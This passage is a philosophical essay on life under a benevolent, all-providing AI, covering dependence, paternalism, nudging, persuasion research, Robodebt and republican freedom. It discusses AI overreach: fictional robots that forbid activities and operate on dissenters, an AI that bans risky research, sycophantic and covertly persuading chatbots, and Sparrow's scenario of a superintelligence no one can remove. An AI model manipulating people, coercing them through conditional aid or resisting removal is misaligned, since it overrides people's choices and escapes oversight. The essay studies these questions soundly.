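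Losing some skills matters more than losing others. Few people mind that they can't light a fire with flint, because nobody expects matches to disappear. Forgetting how to grow food or set a broken leg is more serious if the AI might break down, or if people might one day want to get rid of it. In *2084*, a short story on the investor Joe Lonsdale's blog, rebels who plan to destroy a benevolent AI expect mass starvation, because the economy can't yet run without it. A town could reduce this risk fairly cheaply, without everyone having to stay self-reliant, by paying a few dozen people to practise medicine and farming, much as many towns keep a volunteer fire brigade. These people could also check the AI's work.

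### Whether a life can be too easy

The remaining claim is that people's lives would lack something even if the AI never broke down and everyone kept their skills.

The usual starting point is Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank, unaware that you are there. He thinks most people would refuse to plug in for life, and concludes that people care about more than how their lives feel. In his view, they also want to do things and to be a certain sort of person.

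In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick then tries to improve the offer by adding two more machines. A transformation machine could first make you brave or witty, and a result machine could produce in the real world whatever you would have produced. He thinks something would still be missing, because people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality, and a machine can't do that for them.

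*What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the passage to a Rorschach test because readers find such different arguments in it. People may also refuse to enter the machine partly because they dislike change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, many wanted to stay.

A town with an AI clinic isn't much like Nozick's experience machine, because the food and the neighbours are real. It is closer to his result machine, and whether that is bad depends on the result. A father whose daughter has malaria wants her to recover, and it would be strange for him to mind that a machine cured her. A novelist usually wants to write the novel herself, so an AI that hands her a finished one takes away the part she cared about. Nozick's argument is therefore a reason for the AI to let people do certain things themselves, but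 hardly a reason for it to withhold medicine.

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people could supply the missing difficulty themselves. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that would not be playing golf. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines provide everything, and argued that all activity there would be game-playing. A carpenter who could have a house at the touch of a button but builds one anyway would be playing a game. But the Grasshopper, the book's hero, foresees that many people would find life worthless unless they believed they were useful, and would persuade themselves that somebody really needed their houses.

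Teslo has the same worry about the futures that AI researchers describe. She finds few satisfying answers to how people might stay useful to one another. Playing golf wouldn't make them useful, because nobody needs the ball to go in.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom argues that with good enough technology, leisure could lose much of its point along with work. There is less reason to go for a run if a pill keeps you fit, or to browse the shops if an AI already knows what you will like. He still thinks such lives could contain great pleasure, activities worth doing for their own sake, and goals that people set themselves. People could also give one another purposes. For example, a friend may want a song from you in particular, even if a machine could make a better one. Similarly, the mother in the hospital bed wants a visit from her daughter. Her daughter is still useful to her however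 good the AI is, though that is a smaller role than feeding a family or curing the sick.

In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) focuses on whether people can still steer their own lives. He notes that courts follow precedent to make the law predictable, so that people can plan. An AI that stepped into individual lives whenever it saw an improvement would make planning much harder. He would prefer one that improved the background rules and then left people to work out their own futures. A reader commented that people can predict a human judge because the judge thinks much as they do, which wouldn't be true of a much cleverer AI.

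For the town, this means the AI could wipe out malaria permanently, and residents could rely on its absence as they rely on gravity. But it shouldn't secretly send customers to a failing café, because the owner would then never find out whether her cooking was any good.

### Malaria and mountains

Malaria kills mostly young children, none of whom chose it. Climbing a mountain is also a hardship, but climbers choose it and can usually turn back. It seems obvious that a kind AI should eliminate malaria and let people keep climbing. In most cases it could separate unchosen hardship from chosen hardship in this way, but some cases are harder to decide.

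People sometimes value hardship they never chose. A man who nearly died of malaria may say that it taught him patience and that he wouldn't undo it. He may be right, but those who died of it can't give their opinion, and he presumably wouldn't infect his daughter to teach her patience. His attitude is a good way of living with something that has already happened, but it isn't a reason to let other people get malaria.

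Help can also spoil a challenge even when nobody uses it. If a rescue drone follows the climber up the mountain, she knows that a fall won't kill her, and for some climbers that ruins the climb. She could ask the AI to keep its drones away. A benevolent AI might find it hard to agree, because if she fell, it would have to let her die when it could easily have saved her. But if it always refuses, she can never take the risk that made the climb worthwhile to her.

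*2084* describes an AI that allows people too little risk. It has ended poverty, and nearly everyone is content, but it has also shut down risky work in physics and computing and forbidden anyone to build a business empire. The hero, Bob, is a genius who spends his days pretending to love baseball. The AI offers clever people only safe challenges. Bob's complaint is reasonable up to a point, but some of the work he misses could have endangered everyone else, unlike a climber's fall. A kind AI would have to let people put themselves in a lot of danger, but allow much less danger to bystanders.

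An AI can also make things harder on purpose. The Hechinger Report describes a University of Pennsylvania experiment with nearly 800 Taiwanese teenagers who were learning to program. For half of them, an AI tutor kept adjusting the next problem so that it was neither boring nor hopelessly hard. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) reports on a Cambridge study of 149 sixth-formers. Students whose AI tutor was meant to withhold answers reported more effort than students with a human tutor, but more of them were also stressed (19.2 per cent against 5.8 per cent).

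Afterwards the Cambridge students could choose between easier and harder problems. The kind of help they had received made no difference to their choice, but those who already liked a challenge tended to choose harder problems. If this holds more widely, an AI that leaves difficult things for people to do will suit those who like challenges, and the others won't take them up. Two 20-minute rounds can't show where a liking for challenge comes from. Perhaps people acquire it by having to do hard things when they are young, in which case a generation that never had to might choose very few of them.

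Some difficult work is also valuable because it is necessary, and a hobby can't replace that. A doctor who has spent her life fighting malaria would lose work that matters if the AI eradicated the disease. That loss would be real, but it would be monstrous to keep children ill so that she could go on treating them, and she would presumably agree.

### When this is a libertarian objection

A libertarian could believe everything the critics say about dependence and still think nobody may prevent it. People who own themselves may neglect their talents. Nozick wouldn't plug into the experience machine, but nothing in his theory would allow him to pull somebody else out of it. A council that closed the free clinic to keep the residents tough would be guilty of paternalism, and it would also be stopping Ruth from giving away the use of her own machine.

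What a libertarian may do is refuse the AI's help, and try to talk others into refusing it. The claims about skill and hardship are perfectly good reasons for that. They support a libertarian complaint only when there is also force or fraud. Taxpayers can object if they have to pay for other people's leisure, and Bob can object because the AI forbids the physics he wants to do. Residents could object as well if the AI had lied to them about how hard it would be to manage without it. (An AI that made people work or exercise for their meals would raise a different problem, about the conditions attached to aid.)

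Libertarians who argue from consequences can more easily object to dependence. They may think that people who have never had to look after themselves won't defend their freedom when somebody threatens it, so dependence is bad for liberty in the long run. That is a forecast that neither the cash trials nor the tutoring trials test. Even if it is correct, these libertarians would need a further argument to show that banning the clinic damages liberty less than the clinic does.

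Children are a harder case for all libertarians because a child who has had an AI to answer every question since she could talk never chose to let it do her thinking, as an adult could. Libertarians usually leave such decisions to parents, who already force children to practise fractions and the piano. Parents who wanted a harder upbringing for their children could still provide one, but it would be easier if other families wanted the same, because a child who has to do her homework without the AI will notice that her friends don't.

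## Unwanted duties and the management of everyday life

Suppose the AI that feeds the town notices that residents are becoming unfit and starts requiring them to walk five kilometres before dinner. It is probably right about their health, and the food is free, so residents can't complain about the cost. A resident who would rather stay on his sofa may still think that the AI has no right to decide how he spends his evenings. This is the libertarian objection to paternalism. The AI's kindness doesn't answer it, because the objection is to interfering with people out of kindness.

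### What counts as paternalism

John Stuart Mill gave the objection its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for his own good.

In *Paternalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will do her good. Fining people who skip a check-up fits this definition. Quarantining someone with Ebola doesn't, because the aim is to protect her neighbours. Hiding a man's cigarettes at his request doesn't either.

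It can be hard to tell whether an act interferes with anybody. Dworkin imagines a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it for the first child's benefit. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it isn't clear what the father interfered with. The same problem arises when an AI gives away food that nobody had a right to.

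In his older essay, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill, one utilitarian and one based on the value of free choice itself. Dworkin thinks the utilitarian argument can support only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. A very capable AI would weaken even that presumption, since part of Mill's case was that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do. An AI that had tracked a man's blood sugar for ten years might predict better than he can how a meal will affect him. The argument from free choice is unaffected, because it does not depend on people choosing well.

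Mill did allow some interference, such as holding back a man who is about to walk onto a broken bridge when nobody can warn him in time. Soft paternalists think interference should go no further, so they would let the man cross if he knows the bridge is broken and still wants to. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him anyway.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use a similar case to work out when interference is justified. A woman who wants to go uptown is talking with a friend on a subway platform and absent-mindedly jumps onto a downtown train. Her friend drags her off. They think this was justified because he knew what she would have chosen if she had been paying attention, she was missing a fact, he had no time to tell her, and a tug on the arm was a small burden compared with taking the wrong train, though stopping the whole train would have been too much.

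An AI might know her wishes better than her friend does. But it would rarely lack the time to tell her, because an AI that speaks every language and can reach her earphones could tell her in about a second that she has the wrong train. On this test, better AI should make justified paternalism towards competent adults rarer. London and Heidari also expect errors about what people value to be common, and want designers to minimise paternalism. They are happier with restrictions people choose for themselves, such as software that stops someone sending messages while drunk.

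### An AI that cares what Sam eats

A provider can pressure people by attaching conditions to its help, imposing duties backed by penalties, steering their choices, or removing the alternatives. Suppose Sam has diabetes and loves pastries.

If the AI only recommends a diet, Sam can ignore it, and there is nothing to object to. (He might object if it recommended the diet every twenty minutes.)

Next the AI offers Sam 20 a week for keeping to the diet. This looks like an ordinary offer, because he can refuse and be no worse off than before. But the AI could reach the same result by giving everyone 20 a week and taking it back from people who eat pastries. Either way, dieters end up with 20 and the others with nothing, yet the second version feels like a fine. Whether it is a fine depends on whether Sam was already entitled to the 20.

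That question matters much more when the AI makes Sam's insulin conditional on the diet. London and Heidari define coercion roughly as getting someone to do what you want by threatening to make him worse off when you have no right to do so. They apply it to a carer who makes an old man accept surveillance by threatening to withhold help he relies on. The AI is coercing Sam in the same way if he has a right to insulin. Most libertarians believe he has no such right, in which case the AI is merely declining to make a gift. Strict libertarians therefore have little basis for condemning what looks like the nastiest case on the list. They could say that the AI is behaving cruelly, or that it is breaking a promise if the town closed its old pharmacy on the understanding that the insulin would keep coming. Neither answer applies to a provider that was open about its terms from the start.

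Human providers sometimes have a decent reason for such conditions. A surgeon with one liver to transplant and two patients may ask whether each will stop drinking. An AI that can make unlimited insulin does not need to ration it, so when it imposes a condition on Sam, it is probably trying to change him.

The AI could instead give Sam his insulin but stock no pastries. As long as there is a bakery nearby, this doesn't wrong him, just as a vegetarian restaurant doesn't wrong people who want steak. If free food has put the bakery out of business, Sam has lost something he cared about, though nobody ordered him to do anything, and a strict libertarian still has no complaint. The libertarian can object once the AI stops somebody from opening a new bakery, or controls all the flour and refuses to share it. Sam then has a duty to diet, and the AI is enforcing it just as it would by fining him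 for eating pastries.

A subtler method is to steer people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. In their standard example, a cafeteria puts the healthy food at eye level. They call this libertarian paternalism, since people can still choose cake and some food has to be at eye level anyway.

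That defence is plausible for a cafeteria, where the same shelf faces everybody and many people reach past it. An AI could build a different shelf for each customer. Suppose that putting salad first raises the share of people who choose it from 30 to 40 per cent, while an AI that knows each person's moods and habits raises it to 97. Every customer can still reach the cake, but whether Sam eats it now depends almost entirely on the AI. One way to judge such a nudge is to ask whether it would still work if the AI explained it. A reminder would. A shelf designed around Sam's loneliness on Sunday evenings probably wouldn't. (The test isn't perfect. Some towns paint lane markings close together before a bend so that drivers feel they are going faster, and an illusion like that may survive any amount of explanation.)

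### Duties that come with free services

Some duties arise even when the provider has no wish to improve anyone. An AI can't choose a dose of insulin without knowing Sam's blood sugar, so he has to disclose it. It doesn't need to know whom he had lunch with. That might help a little, but a curious provider could say the same about almost any fact. London and Heidari warn that when people need a service for ordinary life, whoever controls it can demand private information by threatening to lock them out. In their example, a company that runs the only practical way to find a job asks applicants for more and more personal data. A reasonable rule would let the clinic require only the data without which the treatment would fail.

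Other duties exist because some schemes work only if nearly everyone joins. In a town where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects roughly 15 others. Outbreaks die out once more than 1 − 1/15 of residents, or about 93 per cent, are immune. If the vaccine works in 97 per cent of people, about 96 per cent of residents have to take it, so in a town of 1,000 fewer than 40 can safely refuse.

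Compelling the others to get vaccinated isn't paternalism, because an unvaccinated person endangers the baby next door, and Mill's principle would allow it. But the duty depends on the technology. If the vaccine always worked, about 66 residents could refuse it, and a cheap, instant cure for measles would mostly remove the case for compelling anybody. A benevolent AI that imposes a duty like this should therefore try to make it unnecessary.

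### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Welfare recipients also have to prove that they are eligible, and automated government checks of eligibility have gone badly wrong in two rich countries.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Suppose Mia earned 26,000 dollars between January and June, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits from July. Averaging credits her with 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have underreported her income since July, and she owes the government money unless she can show otherwise.

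According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. A government statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some recipients were too ill or distressed to answer the letters. Markers on vulnerable people's files should have exempted them, but the markers often lapsed, and private debt collectors pursued some of these people. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the averaging method, and by the end of 2016 the press and public had attacked it heavily. The government still used it for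 almost three more years. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials investigated families with high scores. A family that had received 10,000 euros and couldn't document a few hundred euros of its own contribution might have to repay all 10,000. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

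In both countries people had to disprove an accusation that had cost the state almost nothing to make. This was hardest for people who were poor, ill or bad at paperwork, the people welfare exists to help. These are strong reasons to distrust a provider that saves money by finding its clients ineligible.

Robodebt and the Dutch case are weak evidence about the AI in the hypothetical. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a competent AI would have looked up what Mia earned in each fortnight. The Dutch model flagged people for investigation, but Dutch officials and judges were responsible for the rule that families must repay everything. Neither scheme was a failed attempt at generosity. An AI that could feed everyone at almost no cost also wouldn't need to check who qualified for food.

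Part of the problem could remain even in a much better system. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day about the residents and gets 99.9 per cent of them right, leaving ten mistakes. Everyone it has wronged complains, and so do 1 per cent of the others, or about 100 people. Only 10 of the roughly 110 complaints, or 9 per cent, are correct. An AI that dismissed them all would be right 91 per cent of the time but would never correct a mistake. It should recheck every complaint from scratch, at its own expense, and keep serving the person who complained in the meantime.

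### Friends, partners and flatmates

Residents may also want the AI to match them with one another. This is mostly harmless, but even clever matching may leave some people single. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that two groups, such as men and women looking for spouses, can always be paired so that no man and woman would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Mathematicians later showed that a man left single in one such arrangement is single in all of them, at least when nobody is indifferent between two candidates. The AI therefore can't find him a wife by rearranging the same people. It has to find new people, change what somebody wants, or pressure a woman who would prefer someone else.

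Assigning flatmates can be worse. Suppose four women are to share two flats, two to each. Anna likes Bella best, Bella likes Cara best, Cara likes Anna best, and all three put Dot last. If Anna is placed with Dot, she can ask to move in with Cara, who would rather live with her than with Bella. The same thing happens whichever of the three is placed with Dot. No allocation will last unless the AI forbids people to move, and then it is governing them, rather than coordinating them, just to keep the housing allocation stable.

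A benevolent AI would presumably feel for Dot. It might ask Cara to have dinner with Dot on Fridays, and Cara might agree and even come to like it. If the AI instead arranged Cara's shifts so that she had nobody else to eat with on Fridays, it would be treating her as a resource for keeping Dot company.

### Settling quarrels

When flatmates quarrel, the AI they turn to may agree with whoever is talking to it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who consulted a flattering AI about a conflict were less willing to repair it, by 28 per cent in a study with hypothetical chats and 10 per cent in one with live chats. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet people trusted it more and were more likely to use it again. So an AI's popularity with residents is poor evidence that it is good for their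 friendships. An AI that declines to flatter isn't being paternalistic, since liberty doesn't include a right to other people's agreement, but it may lose customers to one that flatters.

A mediator who hears both sides should do better. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey, with a refund, two hostile reviews and possible apologies at stake. Some had an AI mediator, some an untrained human one, and some none. The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI stepped in, but showed no measurable improvement after a human did. The AI also proposed trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities, against 7 per cent for humans. But somebody walked away in 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54 per cent without a mediator and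 58 per cent with a human one, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The buyer was always an AI, so the study did not test mediation between two people.

Companies already use AI to help resolve disputes, with the consent of everyone involved. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction cases in September 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), every party must opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft decision and can change it before it becomes final. Early tests suggest that it cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent. Libertarians should have no objection, because people who agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision have consented to it.

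### Agreeing on shared rules

Shared rules are harder, because a town can't give each resident their own law on noise. In the 2000s, the United States began consulting everyone affected as it rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The process took 20 years and its result was widely praised, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on whether AI could make such consultations faster.

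The essay builds on an experiment reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model that is primitive by today's standards. The system was called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five British people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election among the drafts. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

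In one part of the study, a member of each group wrote a statement to compete with the AI's, with a bonus if the others preferred it. The others preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges also found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. Groups became less divided after discussion through the AI, but not after exchanging opinions without it.

"Less divided" here means a higher score on the researchers' measure, which is the percentage who agreed with a proposal minus the percentage who disagreed. A group split four to one in favour scores 60. If the dissenter changes her mind, the score rises to 100, whether she was persuaded or felt outnumbered. Support for the majority position did grow, but there is some evidence that the machine didn't simply override minority views, since it gave them more than proportional weight when it revised a statement. *Accountable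 Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the philosopher Volpe's criticism that optimising for consensus may conflict with the point of deliberation, which is for people to work out their views together. Volpe adds that Habermas himself never said discussion should aim at consensus.

The later *Habermolt* (2026) goes further in relieving people of tasks. It points out that however fast the mediator is, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it has AI representatives deliberate for them. That would free a lot of evenings, but Dot and her neighbours could then live under a compromise on noise without having heard each other's reasons for it. People who find meetings a burden will gladly accept this, and a benevolent AI could let them send a representative while others turn up in person.

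### Open and hidden persuasion

An AI that can persuade people may not need to give orders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions, in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

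The AI seems to win by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. People were bad at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

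Those conversations were openly argumentative. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion, which is closer to what people fear. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

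The two studies agree that open argument works but differ on how worrying that is. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. Karthik Tadepalli, writing on the forum LessWrong, likewise sees no sign of superhuman persuasion in the real world (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

This is only moderately reassuring about the town. A chatbot can influence someone's view of economic policy only when the subject comes up, but an AI that handles Sam's meals, appointments and introductions has a chance to influence those choices several times a day. Small choices, such as what to have for dinner or which e-book to read, may also be easier to steer than political opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot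 that was promoting sponsored titles, in one version covertly. The chatbot changed which book they took without making them value it any less.

A well-meaning AI could avoid most of the problem by telling people what it is trying to do. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots persuade less when people know that persuasion is the aim. But the AI is entitled only to the influence it has on an informed listener. If Sam has heard the case against pastries, knows why the AI is making it, and eats one anyway, the AI has nothing left to do except respect his choice.

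### Tyranny for the victim's good

People feared that kindness could become a form of government long before AI. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a new, mild form of despotism. An immense power stands above a crowd of equal and isolated citizens, sees to their needs, manages their main concerns and organises their pleasures. Tocqueville asks why it shouldn't also spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". The power resembles a parent, except that it tries to keep them children for ever. It hardly ever forces anyone to act, but covers life with small, complicated rules until people lose the habit of acting for themselves.

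He expected citizens to put up with this partly because they would elect the people in charge. The residents who voted for the AI, and who might enthusiastically vote for it again every four years, could be in the same position.

C. S. Lewis's remark that robber barons may be better than moral busybodies comes from a 1949 essay about prisons, in which he attacked the idea that the state should cure criminals instead of punishing them. Experts could then hold a criminal until they judged him well, even after he had served the sentence he deserved, and they might take his protests as a symptom. The same argument applies to Sam. A fine for stealing a pastry ends once he pays it, but a programme to improve his attitude could last for the rest of his life, especially under an AI, which can persist longer than any prison doctor.

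Lewis's argument depends on reformers who have stopped listening. An aligned AI respects the limits it is meant to respect, so it might well treat Sam's protest as a reason to stop. The danger is greatest if the AI has a theory that explains his protest away, because then nothing he says can count against the treatment.

Jack Williamson wrote a story about that danger, "With Folded Hands" (1947). Robots arrive in a small town and offer to do everything for everyone. Their purpose is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do the housework superbly but forbid driving, most sports and anything with a sharp edge. The hero's daughter gives up the violin because the robots play it better. The robots give residents who remain unhappy a drug or a brain operation. Sledge, the old man who invented the robots, tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him too, and he wakes up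 cheerful and convinced that they are marvellous.

Even an aligned AI would need somebody to decide how much danger is acceptable, and people disagree about that. An engineer could fairly object that Williamson's robots have a badly written goal, since they put safety above everything else people care about, and that an aligned AI wouldn't do this. But if an aligned AI applied one setting to a whole town, it would still be too restrictive for climbers and too permissive for anxious people. Sledge's operation is more disturbing, because his approval afterwards is sincere but worthless as evidence, since the robots produced it. An AI that shapes what people want, whether by surgery or by twenty years of arranging shelves to steer their choices, can't cite their contentment as proof that it was right.

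### Pressure from other people

All three writers compare the kind master with people running their own lives, but a defender of the AI can reply that most people have never run their own. Someone who has to please a boss, a landlord, a mother-in-law and a congregation already lives by many small, complicated rules that she didn't choose. Mill recognized this, and thought the pressure of public opinion could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it reaches further into daily life and leaves fewer means of escape.

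Much of this pressure works because people need things from each other. A widow who lives on her brother-in-law's charity might go to his church, laugh at his jokes and not remarry, although he has never threatened her. If the AI offered her food and a flat, she would no longer need to please him. A teenager whose parents would throw him out for being gay, or a wife who stays with a violent husband because he pays the rent, would gain even more. AI provision frees people like these from unwanted duties without giving anybody an order.

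People might also lose something by no longer needing each other's help. Neighbours who don't need to borrow a ladder may never meet, and the brother-in-law's help, however stifling, came from someone who knew her. Social pressure from other people is also easier to escape than pressure from an AI would be. Villagers disagree, forget and lose interest, so a person who offends half of them can often find friends in the other half, whereas an AI that disapproved of her would remember and would disapprove everywhere at once.

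(Some philosophers would add that a provider with that much power over her wrongs her even if it never disapproves of anything.)

Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the AI's terms. If the flat and the food come with no conditions, the widow has more control over her life than she ever had, and what the critics fear is closer to the life she left. If she gets dinner only after a five-kilometre walk, she has stopped depending on her brother-in-law but now depends on a provider that is kinder and much harder to fool.

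## Whether people can be free under a kind and all-powerful AI

Suppose the AI gives the widow food and a flat without conditions and never comments on how she lives. It could still evict her tomorrow, and no one could stop it. Whether that makes her unfree depends on what freedom is.

Most libertarians think of freedom as non-interference, so you are free to the extent that other people don't stop you from doing things. By this standard the widow is about as free as anyone could be. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner defend an older idea, freedom as non-domination. You are dominated if another party has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it, so on their view the widow isn't free at all with respect to the AI. This view is called republican, after the Roman Republic. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, being free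 meant having no boss. According to Queen Mary University of London's *What does it mean to be free?*, Skinner thinks the republican idea of liberty was dominant until the 18th century, when opponents of radical democratic movements overturned it.

### The kind master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example. A master is allowed to whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he is good-natured and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to read his master's moods becomes freer with practice. Many people find that absurd. Republicans say the slaves are unfree throughout, because everything they do depends on the master's permission. Improving his character wouldn't make them freer, but limiting his power or making them less dependent on him would.

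Republicans also think that interference can leave a person free. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob interferes with her when he refuses to hand over the key, but he doesn't dominate her, because she controls what he does. In the same way, Sam could tell the AI to lock up his pastries without being dominated by it.

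Pettit says much the same about laws, provided citizens share control of the government that makes them. Libertarians who borrow the republican idea would have to accept that a town might not dominate anyone by requiring check-ups, if its residents voted for them and could contest and repeal them. They would also have to accept that an all-powerful AI would dominate everyone even if it never gave an order.

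Defenders of non-interference have two good replies to the example of the slaves. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, explains the one that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer developed. They measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her. In Kramer's example, a bully called Barry lets Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest has grovelled. Ernest can eat the apple or keep his dignity, but not both. Similarly, suppose a slave can speak his mind or keep quiet, and visit his sister or stay at home. A master who locks up outspoken slaves removes one of these four combinations, speaking his mind and then visiting his sister. The slave is therefore less free even if he always keeps quiet and is never locked up.

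Goldwater (2020) argues in *Freedom and Actual Interference* that a prison wall interferes with a prisoner even while he sits still, and that a law interferes even with people who obey it. Goldwater thinks slavery works the same way, so a master cannot have slaves without interfering with them.

These replies seem right about real masters, whose kindness usually depends on good behaviour, but they don't apply to the AI. The widow can insult it every morning, campaign to have it scrapped or move to another town, and it will still send her dinner if she wants it. She has all four combinations, and there is no wall. Carter and Kramer would therefore have to say she has lost no freedom, while Pettit would still say she has.

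This makes the AI a better test of the two ideas than slavery is. Slavery involves forced labour, the sale of children and much else that everyone condemns, so it is hard to tell how much of our reaction is to unused power alone. People who are sure the slave is unfree may be much less sure about the widow. *Liberty, slavery and dependency* (2025), a comment on Skinner's latest book, calls slavery both a focal point and a blind spot for theorists of this kind of liberty.

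### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Researchers who worry about this have mostly tried to work out how to make a future AI friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks they have missed the point, since "The pets of kind owners are still pets". His argument draws on Pettit and runs roughly as follows:

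1. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
2. An AI dominates people if it can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to respect their interests as they see them.
3. Power stops being arbitrary only if the people under it can contest its use and, in the last resort, remove whoever holds it.
4. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit or remove its power.
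5. So even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people, and they would not be free.
6. So anyone who cares about human freedom has a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise. An obvious objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only for our benefit, so its power wouldn't be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a dictator who acts only in our interests is still a dictator. A better objection is that the AI could ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates and carry out the result, like a very good civil servant. Sparrow partly accepts this, but he wants power to be "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must justify themselves in terms citizens accept, and that citizens can check them if the justification fails. An AI that listens only by choice meets the first requirement but not the second.

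Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He expects that humans would fail it under a superintelligent AI. They would try to please the AI, much as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. This part of the argument is less convincing for an AI known to be aligned, because people have no reason to flatter an AI if flattery doesn't change what it does.

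Sparrow takes the fourth premise from other writers on superintelligence and calls it an article of faith among them. The premise isn't true of every AI that could end hunger. An AI about as clever as the best human doctors, with no army, couldn't defeat everyone who tried to remove it. Machines of roughly that ability do most of the work in *AI 2040*. Sparrow's argument therefore applies only to an AI powerful enough to defeat everyone who tried to remove it, so it isn't an objection to most AI provision.

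The last step also depends on a judgement about how much freedom is worth. Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes do well to become an AI's pets, but only if the benefits were spectacular. Feeding 645 million hungry people would be a benefit of that kind. Many of them already lack freedom in the republican sense, since people without basic necessities may have to submit to an exploitative employer or rely on somebody's charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that republicans generally want some public provision for basic needs for this reason. The AI would free the widow from her brother-in-law, but it would also put both of them under a much greater power. Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, but it isn't clear how to compare one enormous, unused power with thousands of petty ones that people use every day.

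### The comparison with God

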